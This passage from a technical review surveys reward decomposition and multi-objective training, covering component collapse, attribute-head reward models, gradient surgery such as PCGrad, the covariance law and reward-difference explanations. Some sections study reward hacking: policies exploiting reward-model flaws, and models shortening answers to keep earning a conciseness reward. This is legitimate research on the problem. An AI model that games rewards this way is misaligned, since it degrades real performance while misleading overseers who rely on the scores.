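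A test on three Atari games measured whether each reward went to a single component, on a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for no sharing. The averages were between 0.94 and 0.995. This is good evidence that the components did not share each reward equally, but the score would also be 1 if one component received every reward. Maps of where the agent earned each component are more informative, because they show different components in different parts of the screen. They also suggest that a component may represent a place instead of a kind of event.

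The researchers also had to run every component's policy from the same starting state to estimate J. This is possible in a simulator but rarely on a physical robot. The objective also penalises some sensible splits. For example, a runner can't reach the finish line without covering ground, so J would penalise a split that separated the reward for covering ground from the reward for finishing.

### Splitting the distribution of returns

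*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that needs no resets. Each head predicts the probability of each possible return from its own hidden component. The network then combines these predictions by convolution, which gives the distribution of the total return if the components are independent. Suppose two components can each return only 0 or 1, and the heads predict a 1 with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The total is then 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Real components are often not independent, but a version that modelled their dependence performed worse.

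Training compares only the combined distribution with its target, so the researchers added a disentanglement term to make the heads differ. For each pair of heads, the term takes the action that each head ranks highest and measures how much the predicted total returns of those two actions differ. If each head carries half of the reward, both rank the actions identically and the term is zero. But a large value doesn't guarantee a meaningful split. The term would also be large if one head ranked the actions in reverse order, because its top action would be the worst one.

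The heads also need a way to become different. Swapping two heads leaves the convolution unchanged, so if both receive the same features, nothing determines which should learn which component. Two heads that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay that way. Giving each head a separate block of features had not been enough, so the researchers gave each head an identity code, such as (1, 0) or (0, 1). A small layer turns the code into a vector that multiplies the shared features, so each head receives a different version of them. The code distinguishes the heads but doesn't determine which component each one learns, so the same component could end up in different heads in different runs.

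The researchers added this design to Rainbow, an improved DQN that predicts distributions of returns, and tested it on six Atari games with three runs each. The two-component and three-component versions both scored higher than Rainbow. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one head accounted for most of the reward when the submarine surfaced to deliver divers and refill its oxygen, and the other when it shot sharks. In one playthrough they examined, the first head tended to favour moving up, and the second moving down while firing. The submarine soon ran out of oxygen when the second head controlled it alone.

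The Seaquest heads seem to have different meanings, but the higher scores are weak evidence that the method finds real components. The method also beat Rainbow on Star Gunner, another of the six games, even though that game has only one source of reward. There, one head focused on the top of the screen and the other on the bottom.

Removing the disentanglement term or the identity code lowered the scores. The researchers didn't measure how distinct the heads were in those versions, so this experiment doesn't show whether the heads collapsed.

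### Splitting by what each part depends on

RD² instead distinguishes components by the features each one needs. In Monster-Treasure, the treasure reward depends on the positions of the agent and the treasure, and the monster reward depends on the positions of the agent and the monster. For each component, RD² learns a mask that selects its features. One loss makes the predicted components add up to the total reward, another keeps the masks small, and a third encourages each mask to include a feature the other leaves out.

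| Split | Features of part 1 | Features of part 2 | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure and monster | agent, treasure | agent, monster | 4 |
| Half and half | all three | all three | 6 |
| All and nothing | all three | none | 3 |

Keeping the masks small is not enough to prevent collapse, because the split that uses the fewest features in total is the one where one mask includes all of them and the other includes none. The third loss penalizes this split because the empty mask includes no feature that the full mask lacks.

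In Monster-Treasure, Lin and colleagues recovered the correct masks from the total reward alone. When the agent met the treasure and the monster together, the total reward was 0, but the network predicted 1.92 for one component and −1.84 for the other.

Even these masks don't make the split unique, because both components depend on the agent's position. Adding any function of that position to one component and subtracting it from the other leaves the masks unchanged. In the four examples the researchers list, each component's prediction is off by 0.08 to 0.16, and the two errors always have opposite signs, as expected if training corrects only their sum.

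The split was less clean in some Atari games. In Gopher, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. For one catch, the network assigned 0.61 to the gopher component and 0.21 to the hole-filling component, so about a quarter of the reward went to the wrong component.

RD² learned faster than Rainbow and the earlier distributional method, averaged over three runs per game. One NeurIPS reviewer of *RD2* (2020) was sceptical of the large margin and warned that tuning on a few Atari games can give unrepresentative results. The reviewer later accepted the choice of games, which the researchers had picked because they have several sources of reward. Another reviewer asked whether the method would produce empty components if it had more heads than there were sources. The Atari experiments used only two heads, so they didn't test this.

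When the researchers removed the loss that keeps the masks different, RD² produced a trivial split that did not speed up learning. This is the most direct evidence that such methods need a term to prevent collapse. But the researchers didn't report how distinct the components were with and without the loss, or how many runs collapsed. Papers on learned splits often assert that these terms are necessary, but their experiments mostly compare game scores.

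### Reward models with named attributes

In a reward model with one head per attribute, each head can learn only what its labels contain, even though having human-labelled examples of each attribute makes the design seem safer. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 responses, has human ratings for five attributes. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well one rater's scores agreed with the other raters', and how much of the variation in scores came from differences between prompts.

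| Attribute | Agreement between raters | Share of variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| Correctness | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Verbosity | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Complexity | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.26 | 0.08 |

Raters agree so little about coherence that the coherence head has a weak signal to learn from. The complexity head, by contrast, can predict much of the variation from the prompt alone, and would then give almost the same score to every response to that prompt. If a developer normalised this score separately within each group, as GDPO does, the small remaining differences would count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

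Labels can also be reliable for one attribute and unreliable for another. *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (2026) found this in video reward models. Removing suspect examples by one combined score would leave many of the unreliable labels in place.

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what the heads learn. They trained a reward model on the five HelpSteer2 attributes and evaluated it on RM-Bench, which pairs a better response with a worse one. The better response is more detailed in some pairs and more concise in others, and in the rest the two share a style but differ in key information. The table shows how much higher, on average, each head scored the better response.

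| Head | Better response more detailed | Same style | Better response more concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Correctness | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Coherence | 0.41 | 0.07 | −0.28 |
| Complexity | 0.90 | 0.17 | −0.56 |
| Verbosity | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The verbosity head barely responds to the difference in detail. The coherence and complexity heads favour the more detailed response whether or not it is better, while the helpfulness and correctness heads favour the more concise one. When the style is the same, the correctness head gives both responses the same average score. The heads still behave differently from one another, but several have lost much of the meaning their names suggest. However, this was a weak baseline model, and its scores varied widely around these averages.

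### Attribute heads and reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns higher scores by exploiting flaws in a reward model while its real performance gets worse. Scoring attributes separately might make this harder, because a response would have to look good in several ways at once. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained an overall head and five attribute heads on one shared trunk. The overall head learned from pairs of responses labelled better and worse, and the attribute heads learned from HelpSteer2. The researchers then trained a small language model against the reward model with PPO, and used a larger reward model to judge its responses.

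On prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, quality kept rising with the joint model but fell with ODIN, an earlier method with one head for quality and another for length. Separating out only length was therefore not enough. But the overall head alone worked about as well as a combination of the overall and attribute scores. The attribute labels therefore seem to have helped by improving the shared trunk, and the policy did not need separate scores as its reward.

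Zhang and colleagues also used the joint model's attribute heads to score responses during training. When the reward came from an ordinary single-score model, only the complexity and verbosity scores rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When the reward came from the joint model's overall head, all five rose. On its own, this second result could mean that the responses improved in every way or that all five heads had come to track one general score. The first result rules out complete collapse, because the same heads moved in opposite directions, but it doesn't show whether heads that moved together, such as helpfulness and correctness, measure different things.

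Joint training also made the attribute heads' average better at picking the preferred response. Its score on RewardBench, a test of this ability, rose from 66.0 to 79.9 with a 7-billion-parameter model. This test can't detect collapse, because five heads that all gave the same good overall score would do just as well. The paper's theory doesn't rule out collapse either. It shows that a high overall score guarantees a minimum average across the attributes, but it assumes that the two are positively correlated and doesn't bound any single attribute.

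### Telling collapse from correlation and rarity

Similar scores from different heads do not by themselves prove collapse, because the things the heads measure can be correlated. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), scores on five criteria had correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 across 210 attempts, which suggests only two or three underlying factors. Yet each criterion added information about whether an attempt was acceptable.

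A head can also look collapsed because its reward component is rarely nonzero. If a walking robot almost never falls, the head for falls should predict values close to zero most of the time. It has collapsed only if it also predicts zero when the robot is about to fall.

Several checks can help to separate these cases:

- Hide a known split from the algorithm and see whether it recovers the parts, as Lin and colleagues did with Monster-Treasure.
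- Test rare components on states or responses where they matter. An average over ordinary data says little about a falls head.
- Look for cases where the attributes conflict. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave a language model separate output heads for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which began as near-copies. After training, the heads' responses differed by less than 0.01 on every score. On data where helpfulness and honesty conflicted, the helpfulness head led by 0.015 on helpfulness and the honesty head by 0.010 on honesty. These heads generate text instead of grading it, but the same test works for reward heads.
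- Pair each head with the wrong label. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who valued an attribute gave higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it. The coefficient was 0.93 with the correct attribute and −0.06 on average with a different one.
- Subtract what the attributes have in common and test what is left. In the same study, ratings of seven attributes were strongly correlated, but the differences between them still had an effect after the researchers removed the average, with a coefficient of 0.29 and a standard error of 0.08.
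- Leave out one component and see whether the ranking changes. When *VAHBench* (2026), a test of video-making agents, dropped consistency from its three measures of quality, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.286 with the original.

A head that outputs random numbers would also change the ranking and correlate little with the others. Low correlation is therefore reassuring only if the head also gives consistent results, for example when a different group of people labels the same responses.

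## Interference between objectives during policy training

Even if every reward component is accurate and distinct, training a single policy for one objective can make it worse at another. Sometimes the objectives truly conflict, as when an already efficient robot must use more energy to walk faster. In other cases, a policy that does better on both objectives exists, but training doesn't find it.

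Interference is easiest to tell apart from a real trade-off when the scores for both objectives fall under one training method and rise under another. Shen and colleagues found this on data where the labels for helpfulness and honesty disagreed. Their Llama model began with scores of 0.58 for helpfulness and 0.30 for honesty. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With one output head for both objectives, the scores fell to 0.34 and 0.07. With a separate head for each objective and their outputs averaged, the scores rose to 0.61 and 0.35. Two methods without separate heads did about as well, so separate heads aren't essential. Because both scores could improve together, a trade-off between the objectives doesn't explain the first model's drop in scores.

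### Conflicting gradients

Objectives' gradients can conflict in the policy just as heads' gradients can in a shared trunk. Each gradient here points in the direction that improves its objective fastest. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting if their cosine is negative, which means they point more than 90 degrees apart. Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

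g₁ → g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ and g₂ → g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁.

It then adds the results. Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (6, 0) for speed and (−2, 2) for saving energy. Their inner product is −12 and their cosine is −0.71. PCGrad changes the speed gradient to (6, 0) + 1.5 × (−2, 2) = (3, 3) and the energy gradient to (−2, 2) + ⅓ × (6, 0) = (0, 2). The table shows how fast each objective changes under the resulting update. The last row shows a variant that gives speed priority by changing only the energy gradient.

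| Rule | Update | Speed | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, 2) | +24 | −4 |
| PCGrad | (3, 5) | +18 | +4 |
| PCGrad with priority for speed | (6, 2) | +36 | −8 |

Energy saving gets worse under the plain sum but improves under PCGrad. It gets even worse under the priority rule than under the plain sum, because the rule stops the energy gradient from slowing the gain in speed but doesn't stop the speed gradient from harming energy saving.

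Yu and colleagues note that conflict is not harmful on its own. The plain sum gives up 4 on energy to gain 24 on speed, which is the right exchange if the designer chose the weights well. They argue that conflict does damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the objectives curve sharply. The gradients then change so much within one step that the dominant objective gains less than its initial gradient predicts and the other loses more. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad update does at least as well on the total as an ordinary update if the conflict, the difference in gradient size, the curvature and the learning rate are all large enough.

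PCGrad can also stop too early. If the gradients are (6, 0) and (−2, 0), the projections reduce both to zero, so the policy does not change even though following the plain sum, (4, 0), would raise the total. Improving one objective at that point worsens the other, and PCGrad ignores the weights that the designer set for such cases. Yu and colleagues expect noise to keep gradients from being exactly opposite in practice. With more than two objectives, the order of the projections also matters. Liu and colleagues, who developed CAGrad, note that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step.

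### Protecting a robot's task

Munn and colleagues adapted PCGrad to PPO for robots trained with both task rewards and regularisers. Their method, GCR-PPO, gives the critic one head per reward and computes a separate policy gradient for each. When a task reward conflicts with a regulariser, GCR-PPO changes only the regulariser's gradient. When two task rewards or two regularisers conflict, it projects both gradients, as PCGrad does. It scales all the advantages by the same factor, which keeps the original balance between rewards, whereas normalising each advantage separately would change it.

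In tests on 13 simulated tasks from the IsaacLab benchmark, with ten runs each, GCR-PPO scored higher than ordinary PPO on 10 tasks. Its average gain across all 13 was 4.6 per cent. Four of the gains were statistically significant, and so was one loss, on a four-legged robot crossing rough ground. Most of the average gain came from two tasks, a simulated humanoid (19 per cent) and a robot that had to walk while controlling its arms (34 per cent). The average gain on the other eleven was only about 0.6 per cent.

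Both methods were trained on the same total reward, so a higher score than PPO's means PPO missed a better policy. The two large gains therefore point to a problem in learning rather than a true trade-off between rewards. Gains also tended to be larger on tasks with more conflicting pairs of gradients (rank correlation 0.74). But tasks with more rewards have more pairs, so some of this correlation may reflect how complicated the tasks were.

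The researchers then added up to four extra objectives to a humanoid running task and up to six to a throwing task. They also tested GCR-PPO without its priority rule, and a version that split the critic but did not modify the gradients.

| Version | Change from PPO, 13 standard tasks | Change from PPO, running and throwing |
|---|---|---|
| Split critic only | +2.1% | −12.0% |
| Projection without priority | +4.8% | −17.3% |
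| Projection with priority | +4.6% | +41.2% |

On the standard tasks, the split critic alone produced almost half the gain, and priority added nothing. Priority mattered on the custom tasks, mainly because throwing got 65 per cent worse without it. Even with priority, throwing improved by only 2.6 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for running. Some of the randomly chosen goals were impossible to combine, such as using minimal energy while taking very long strides, and no gradient method can remove that kind of trade-off. GCR-PPO also took up to 54 per cent longer to train, and its results varied more between runs.

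### The covariance law

Gradients are expensive to compute separately in a large language model, but a developer can see from the rewards alone whether an objective is likely to suffer. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider a small update that raises the probability of responses with high total scores while keeping the policy close to its current form. If η is the size of the step, rₘ is the reward for objective m and s is the total, then

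change in average rₘ ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, s).

The covariance is taken over the model's possible responses to a prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive if responses with above-average totals also tend to be above average on objective m. The update makes responses with above-average totals more likely, so objective m improves if the covariance is positive and worsens if it is negative.

If the total reward is a weighted sum, s = λ₁r₁ + … + λₘrₘ, each objective's covariance with s is the weighted sum of its covariances with all the rewards, including its own variance. Suppose a hard objective has variance 0.04, an easy one has variance 0.25, and their covariance is −0.06.

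| Weights (hard, easy) | Hard objective's covariance with total | Easy objective's covariance with total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02 | 0.25 − 0.06 = +0.19 |
| 2, 1 | 0.08 − 0.06 = +0.02 | 0.25 − 0.12 = +0.13 |

When the two objectives have equal weights, the hard one falls. Doubling its weight makes both rise, as does any weight between 1.5 and about 4.2 times that of the easy objective. Improving one reward therefore doesn't require reducing the other at this point in training, even though the two are negatively correlated. Such a range of weights exists for any two rewards that vary, unless their correlation is exactly −1.

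Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation, as GDPO does within each group, would also work here, giving covariances with the new total of +0.08 and +0.20. With three or more rewards, this method doesn't guarantee positive covariances, because one reward can be negatively correlated with several others at once.

The law covers only one small step, and repeated steps can produce a bad policy. Suppose a model earns one point each for accuracy, clarity and brevity, and most of its answers are either long, muddled and correct, earning 1 point, or short, clear and wrong, earning 2. Each update shifts probability towards the wrong answers. A short, clear, correct answer would earn 3, but if the model almost never writes one, training has little chance to reinforce it.

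### Nine algorithms on the same rewards

Lu and Jiang tested whether the choice of algorithm prevents interference between objectives. They trained language models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, with rewards of 0 or 1 for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. They compared the equally weighted sum with eight other methods. Four of these combine the rewards differently or change their weights during training, and the other four work with each objective's gradient or loss. They counted it as interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15 per cent of its range while another improved.

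On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell under eight of the nine methods, and the ninth, PAMA, failed to learn the task. On an instruction-tuned version of the same model, accuracy peaked at 0.53 to 0.58 and then fell by 0.10 to 0.16, ending below where it had started. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the objectives interfered only under the plain sum, and seven of the other eight methods improved all three objectives. These were single runs, but larger models showed a similar split, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base and rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base.

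Reinforcement learning can also be unstable with a single reward, so the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, with three runs per version.

| Training | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Equally weighted sum of all three | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Most of the fall therefore came from training on the objectives together, but this doesn't show that learning failed. The final scores for accuracy, clarity and conciseness add up to about 2.3 for joint training and 2.0 for training on accuracy alone, so the jointly trained model is better by the stated weights. Joint training may have traded some accuracy for conciseness because the weights favored that trade.

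The conciseness reward complicates that comparison. A response earned it by being shorter than the average of all responses so far in the same run, so the standard differed between runs and the model could keep earning the reward by writing ever shorter responses. All six of the paper's datasets included this reward, and the worst collapses came with extreme shortening. On XSum, a summarisation task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054. In code, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424. A fixed length limit might have done less damage. But the reward can't be the whole explanation, because most methods worked with it on Qwen3.

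### Falling accuracy without conflicting gradients

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the objectives' gradients on three models. The cosines were mostly zero or positive and moved towards zero during training, yet accuracy fell. If no two gradients conflict, a small step along their sum can't lower any objective, because each objective's own gradient raises it and the other gradients don't lower it.

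The covariance law didn't predict this fall either. On MATH-500, fewer than 1 per cent of training prompts had a negative covariance for any objective, and on XSum about 2 per cent had one for coverage. The law did better on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The helpfulness reward, which was really a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on about 42 per cent of prompts. That reward ended 0.04 below its starting value, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

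Lu and Jiang attribute the law's wrong predictions to its being local, since it describes the effect of one step and not of many. The errors could also arise because the law treats each prompt's responses separately, while a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so an update that helps on one problem can hurt on another. Another possible reason is that the researchers computed covariances on training prompts but reported accuracy only on test problems. If accuracy kept rising on the training problems, the fall in test accuracy would be a failure to generalise, which gradients and covariances from the training data would not reveal.

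### Raising the weight of a struggling objective

Lu and Jiang used the law to build COVER, which monitors the covariance between each reward and how strongly each response is updated. When an objective's recent average covariance is below a target, COVER raises its weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. COVER adds almost no computation because it needs no separate gradients.

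The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500, averaged over three runs.

| Target for accuracy | Fall from peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Conciseness | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 0.149 | 0.358 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.351 | 0.979 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 0.128 | 0.389 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 0.101 | 0.435 | 0.859 | 189 |

At the highest target, COVER reduced the fall in accuracy by about a third, but conciseness dropped by more than accuracy gained. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another. The accuracy covariance usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16, and a target within that range didn't help. COVER could not reach targets of 0.20 or more, so it raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74 per cent of the total at the highest target. At those targets it acted much like a fixed schedule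 of rising weights, and comparing the two would show whether monitoring the covariance adds anything.

A test on IFEval came closer to this by fixing the weights at COVER's own averages. The fixed weights scored 0.676 for following instructions, compared with 0.714 for COVER, which suggests that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed weights did better on helpfulness, scoring 0.764 compared with COVER's 0.729.

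COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. In the code task, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090. On XSum, coverage lost nearly half its value within ten steps, before the weights had changed much, and COVER ended no better than the plain sum. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the fall in accuracy, and a target of 0.40 made the fall larger on average. With GRPO, which developers use widely, instead of REINFORCE++, COVER only matched the plain sum on all three small models, and two of them still suffered interference.

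### Why some models suffer and others don't

To explain the difference between models, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If V is the policy's current average total reward for a prompt and V* is the best achievable, the condition is

½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ(V* − V), with μ above zero.

It means the gradient can't vanish while the policy is still far from the best total, so training can't stall at a poor total. The lower bound for μ is larger when the model gives the best response a high probability, when that response has a high score, and when the gradients for its individual tokens reinforce each other. A model with a small μ may end up giving responses that satisfy only the easy objectives. In the earlier example, a model that sometimes writes short, clear, correct answers can learn from them, while one that almost never does will drift towards short wrong answers.

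This fits the contrast between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but it remains a hypothesis. The researchers didn't measure μ, because computing the necessary quantities for a large model would take too much computation, and a training method based on an approximation didn't improve results. The bound also depends on the probability of one exact response. If a response has 100 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, so the bound may guarantee nothing for either family of models. Even if μ is large, an individual objective can still fall while the total rises.

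### What gradient surgery can repair

PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, so it would have had little effect in Lu and Jiang's experiments. They didn't test PCGrad, but they did test MGDA, which searches for an update that improves every objective at once. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell by 0.42 with MGDA, the largest fall of any method.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, tested PCGrad directly. They trained Qwen3-4B for helpfulness and harmlessness, computing a separate gradient for each. Their method, ORPG, uses PCGrad's projection when the gradients conflict. When the gradients agree, it mixes in copies rescaled to be closer in size, so that the larger one dominates less. The rescaling reduces a ninefold difference in size to a threefold one. The table gives averages over three runs.

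| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.563 | 6.859 |
| Rebalancing and projection (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 |

The runs with the plain sum and PCGrad recorded no conflicts, so the two methods were identical in practice and the small difference between them is noise. Nearly all of the improvement came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. But the same two reward models provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from exploiting their flaws.

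In their mathematics experiments, Fang and colleagues gave correctness priority over response length. The plain sum reached 66.0 per cent accuracy. Rebalancing alone lowered this to 65.5 per cent, and adding projection to rebalancing raised it to 66.7. Projection without rebalancing reached 66.2 per cent, a gain over the plain sum about as small as the variation between runs.

Gradient surgery has more conflicts to resolve when a model learns from different kinds of prompt. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics problems and general chat in the same batches, and found frequent conflicts between the two gradients. They compared PCGrad on the whole model's gradient with a version that detects conflicts separately in each module, such as an attention layer. They averaged scores over mathematics,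 chat, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Plain mixing | PCGrad on whole gradient | PCGrad on each module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary PCGrad, although the modular version's lead on Llama widened, to 32.6 against 30.3, when the researchers added instruction following as a third kind of training. On Qwen, the gain was mainly in chat, where ordinary PCGrad raised the average from 38.0 to 49.4, while mathematics barely changed. Cai and colleagues do not report how much these scores varied between training runs.

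When Llama was trained on chat prompts first and mathematics prompts second, its chat average ended at −0.1, compared with 31.0 in the opposite order. Changing the proportions in a mixed batch didn't solve the interference either. Qwen did worse at mathematics after training on a mixture with even 90 per cent mathematics than after training on mathematics alone.

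## What component values can and cannot say about an agent's motives

A total reward can hide interference between objectives. Designers who keep a separate value for each component hope to detect this interference and understand why the agent acts as it does. Saulières (2026) states in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that once a designer has split the reward into comprehensible types, anyone who wants to understand an agent's choice can simply look at the type of reward it is trying to maximise.

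Component values can show which predictions made one action score higher than another, at least in an agent that chooses actions by adding up its heads' outputs. It is harder to tell whether they also show what the agent is trying to obtain.

### Comparing two actions

A high component value does not explain a choice if the alternatives have the same value on that component. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore compare actions in pairs. Their reward difference explanation for preferring action a₁ to action a₂ in state s is the list of differences

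Δₖ(s, a₁, a₂) = Qₖ(s, a₁) − Qₖ(s, a₂),

with one entry for each component k. A positive entry is a reason for a₁ and a negative entry is a reason against it. The table compares the walking robot's short step with its long stride, using the weighted values from the first example and adding a fourth component for keeping the head steady.

| Component | Short step | Long stride | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
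| Forward progress | 1.90 | 3.90 | −2.00 |
| Energy | −0.95 | −1.45 | +0.50 |
| Falls | 0 | −1.80 | +1.80 |
| Steady head | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.35 | +0.40 |

A list like this becomes hard to read with ten or more components, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Its positive part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. The short step's only disadvantage is 2.00 of lost progress. The lower risk of falling doesn't outweigh that on its own, but with the energy saving the total is 2.30, so the explanation omits the steadier head.

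The negative part shows why the positive part can't be smaller. Without its smallest member, the energy saving, the positive part totals 1.80. The negative part is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total exceeds 1.80, and here that set contains only the lost progress. So the robot takes the short step because it is safer and uses less energy, and safety alone would not have made up for the lost progress.

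However, a reason in the positive part isn't always necessary for the choice. Suppose the advantages are 5, 4 and 4, and the disadvantages add up to 6. The positive part contains the 5 and one of the 4s, but the agent would make the same choice if any one of the three advantages were removed, because the other two would still add up to more than 6.

Some explanations use only the component values of the chosen action, without comparing them with those of the alternatives. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* describes a robot arm that picks up objects according to their colour and shape. Its simplest explanation for a choice is the component with the highest value for the chosen object. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, so the explanation is colour. But another blue cube was available with values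 of 0.577 for colour and 0.426 for shape, so the chosen cube was slightly worse on colour and better on shape. The paper also uses reward differences, which correctly identify shape as the reason for choosing the first cube over the second.

### How strongly each component pushes on an action

A robot that sets the force on each joint has endless alternatives to every action, so a designer can't compare them all in pairs. MacGlashan and colleagues wanted to know how far the best policy's action would move if the reward had never included component i. Finding out exactly would mean training a new agent for every component. Their influence measure instead keeps the trained heads, takes one small step uphill from the policy's action a with and without component i, and measures the distance between the two results:

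Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖.

Q₋ᵢ is the composite value without component i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the size of the step. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ = wᵢQᵢ, the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ|‖∇ₐQᵢ(s, a)‖. A component's influence therefore depends on how steeply its weighted value changes around the chosen action, not on how large that value is.

Suppose the robot chooses only the length of its stride, a, and currently takes a stride of 1.

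| Component | Weighted value | Value at a = 1 | Slope at a = 1 | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for staying healthy | 50 + 0.1a | 50.1 | 0.1 | 1.6% |
| Forward progress | 4a | 4 | 4 | 65.6% |
| Energy | −a² | −1 | −2 | 32.8% |

The bonus is by far the largest value, but it has almost no influence on which stride the robot chooses, because the robot receives nearly all of the bonus with any stride.

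Each component's share of the influence on an action depends on how close the policy is to the best action. The total value peaks at a stride of 2.05, where the components' slopes cancel out and progress and energy each have about half the influence. No component can have more than half at a peak like this, because the slopes of the others must add up to cancel its own. A share well above half usually means that the policy has not reached the peak or that the action is at its limit.

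Plotting the shares over an episode can show when the agent's priorities change. In one run on the obstacle version of Bipedal Walker, MacGlashan and colleagues found that forward progress had more influence than the fall penalty except at two points, one when the robot was in danger of falling into a pit and one when it could no longer move forward and stood still, apparently because standing was better than falling.

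### Diagnoses that led to repairs

The same measure showed that the fall penalty dominated early in training on this course, which could leave the agent standing still. At first, the forward head predicted almost no reward, in effect predicting that the agent would not move. Forward progress became the stronger influence as the agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started its weight at 0.01 and raised it to nearly 1 over a million updates. In ten trials, agents trained this way made significantly more forward progress over the first 200,000 updates than agents trained with a constant weight.

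This is the best evidence in the paper that influence can identify a cause, because the researchers changed the component it identified and the behaviour changed as they expected. But they did not lower another component's weight for comparison, and a designer might have suspected the fall penalty anyway. Agents with the constant weight also eventually learned good policies.

A second diagnosis came from comparing each head's predictions with the rewards that followed. In Lunar Lander, the predictions for the landing reward stayed flat just before the reward arrived, when they should have been rising. The simulator gives the reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's inputs don't change in between. With a reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, the correct value rises from about 78 to 100 over the last 25 steps, but a network that receives the same input at each step can only make the same prediction.

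The researchers added an input that counts the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving. They then trained two new models, one with this input and one without, to predict the landing reward from 2,000 recorded attempts. On the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings, the extra input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation with the true return from 0.521 to 0.996. The test used recordings from an existing policy, so it doesn't measure whether the input improves landing skill. A single critic could have shown that something was wrong near the end of an episode, but separate heads showed which reward was responsible.

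Separate values also showed how much Lunar Lander agents rely on shaping rewards, which guide the agent towards success before it has achieved any. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash would seem to matter most, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted mainly of shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. MacGlashan and colleagues averaged their influence measure over ten runs and similarly found that the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence throughout training.

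The agreement between two different measures is useful, but neither result shows that the agent would ignore a crash. Slowing down earns the speed reward and prevents crashes, so both components favour the same action. Only a situation where they favour different actions would show which component determines what the agent does.

### Predictions of futures that never happen

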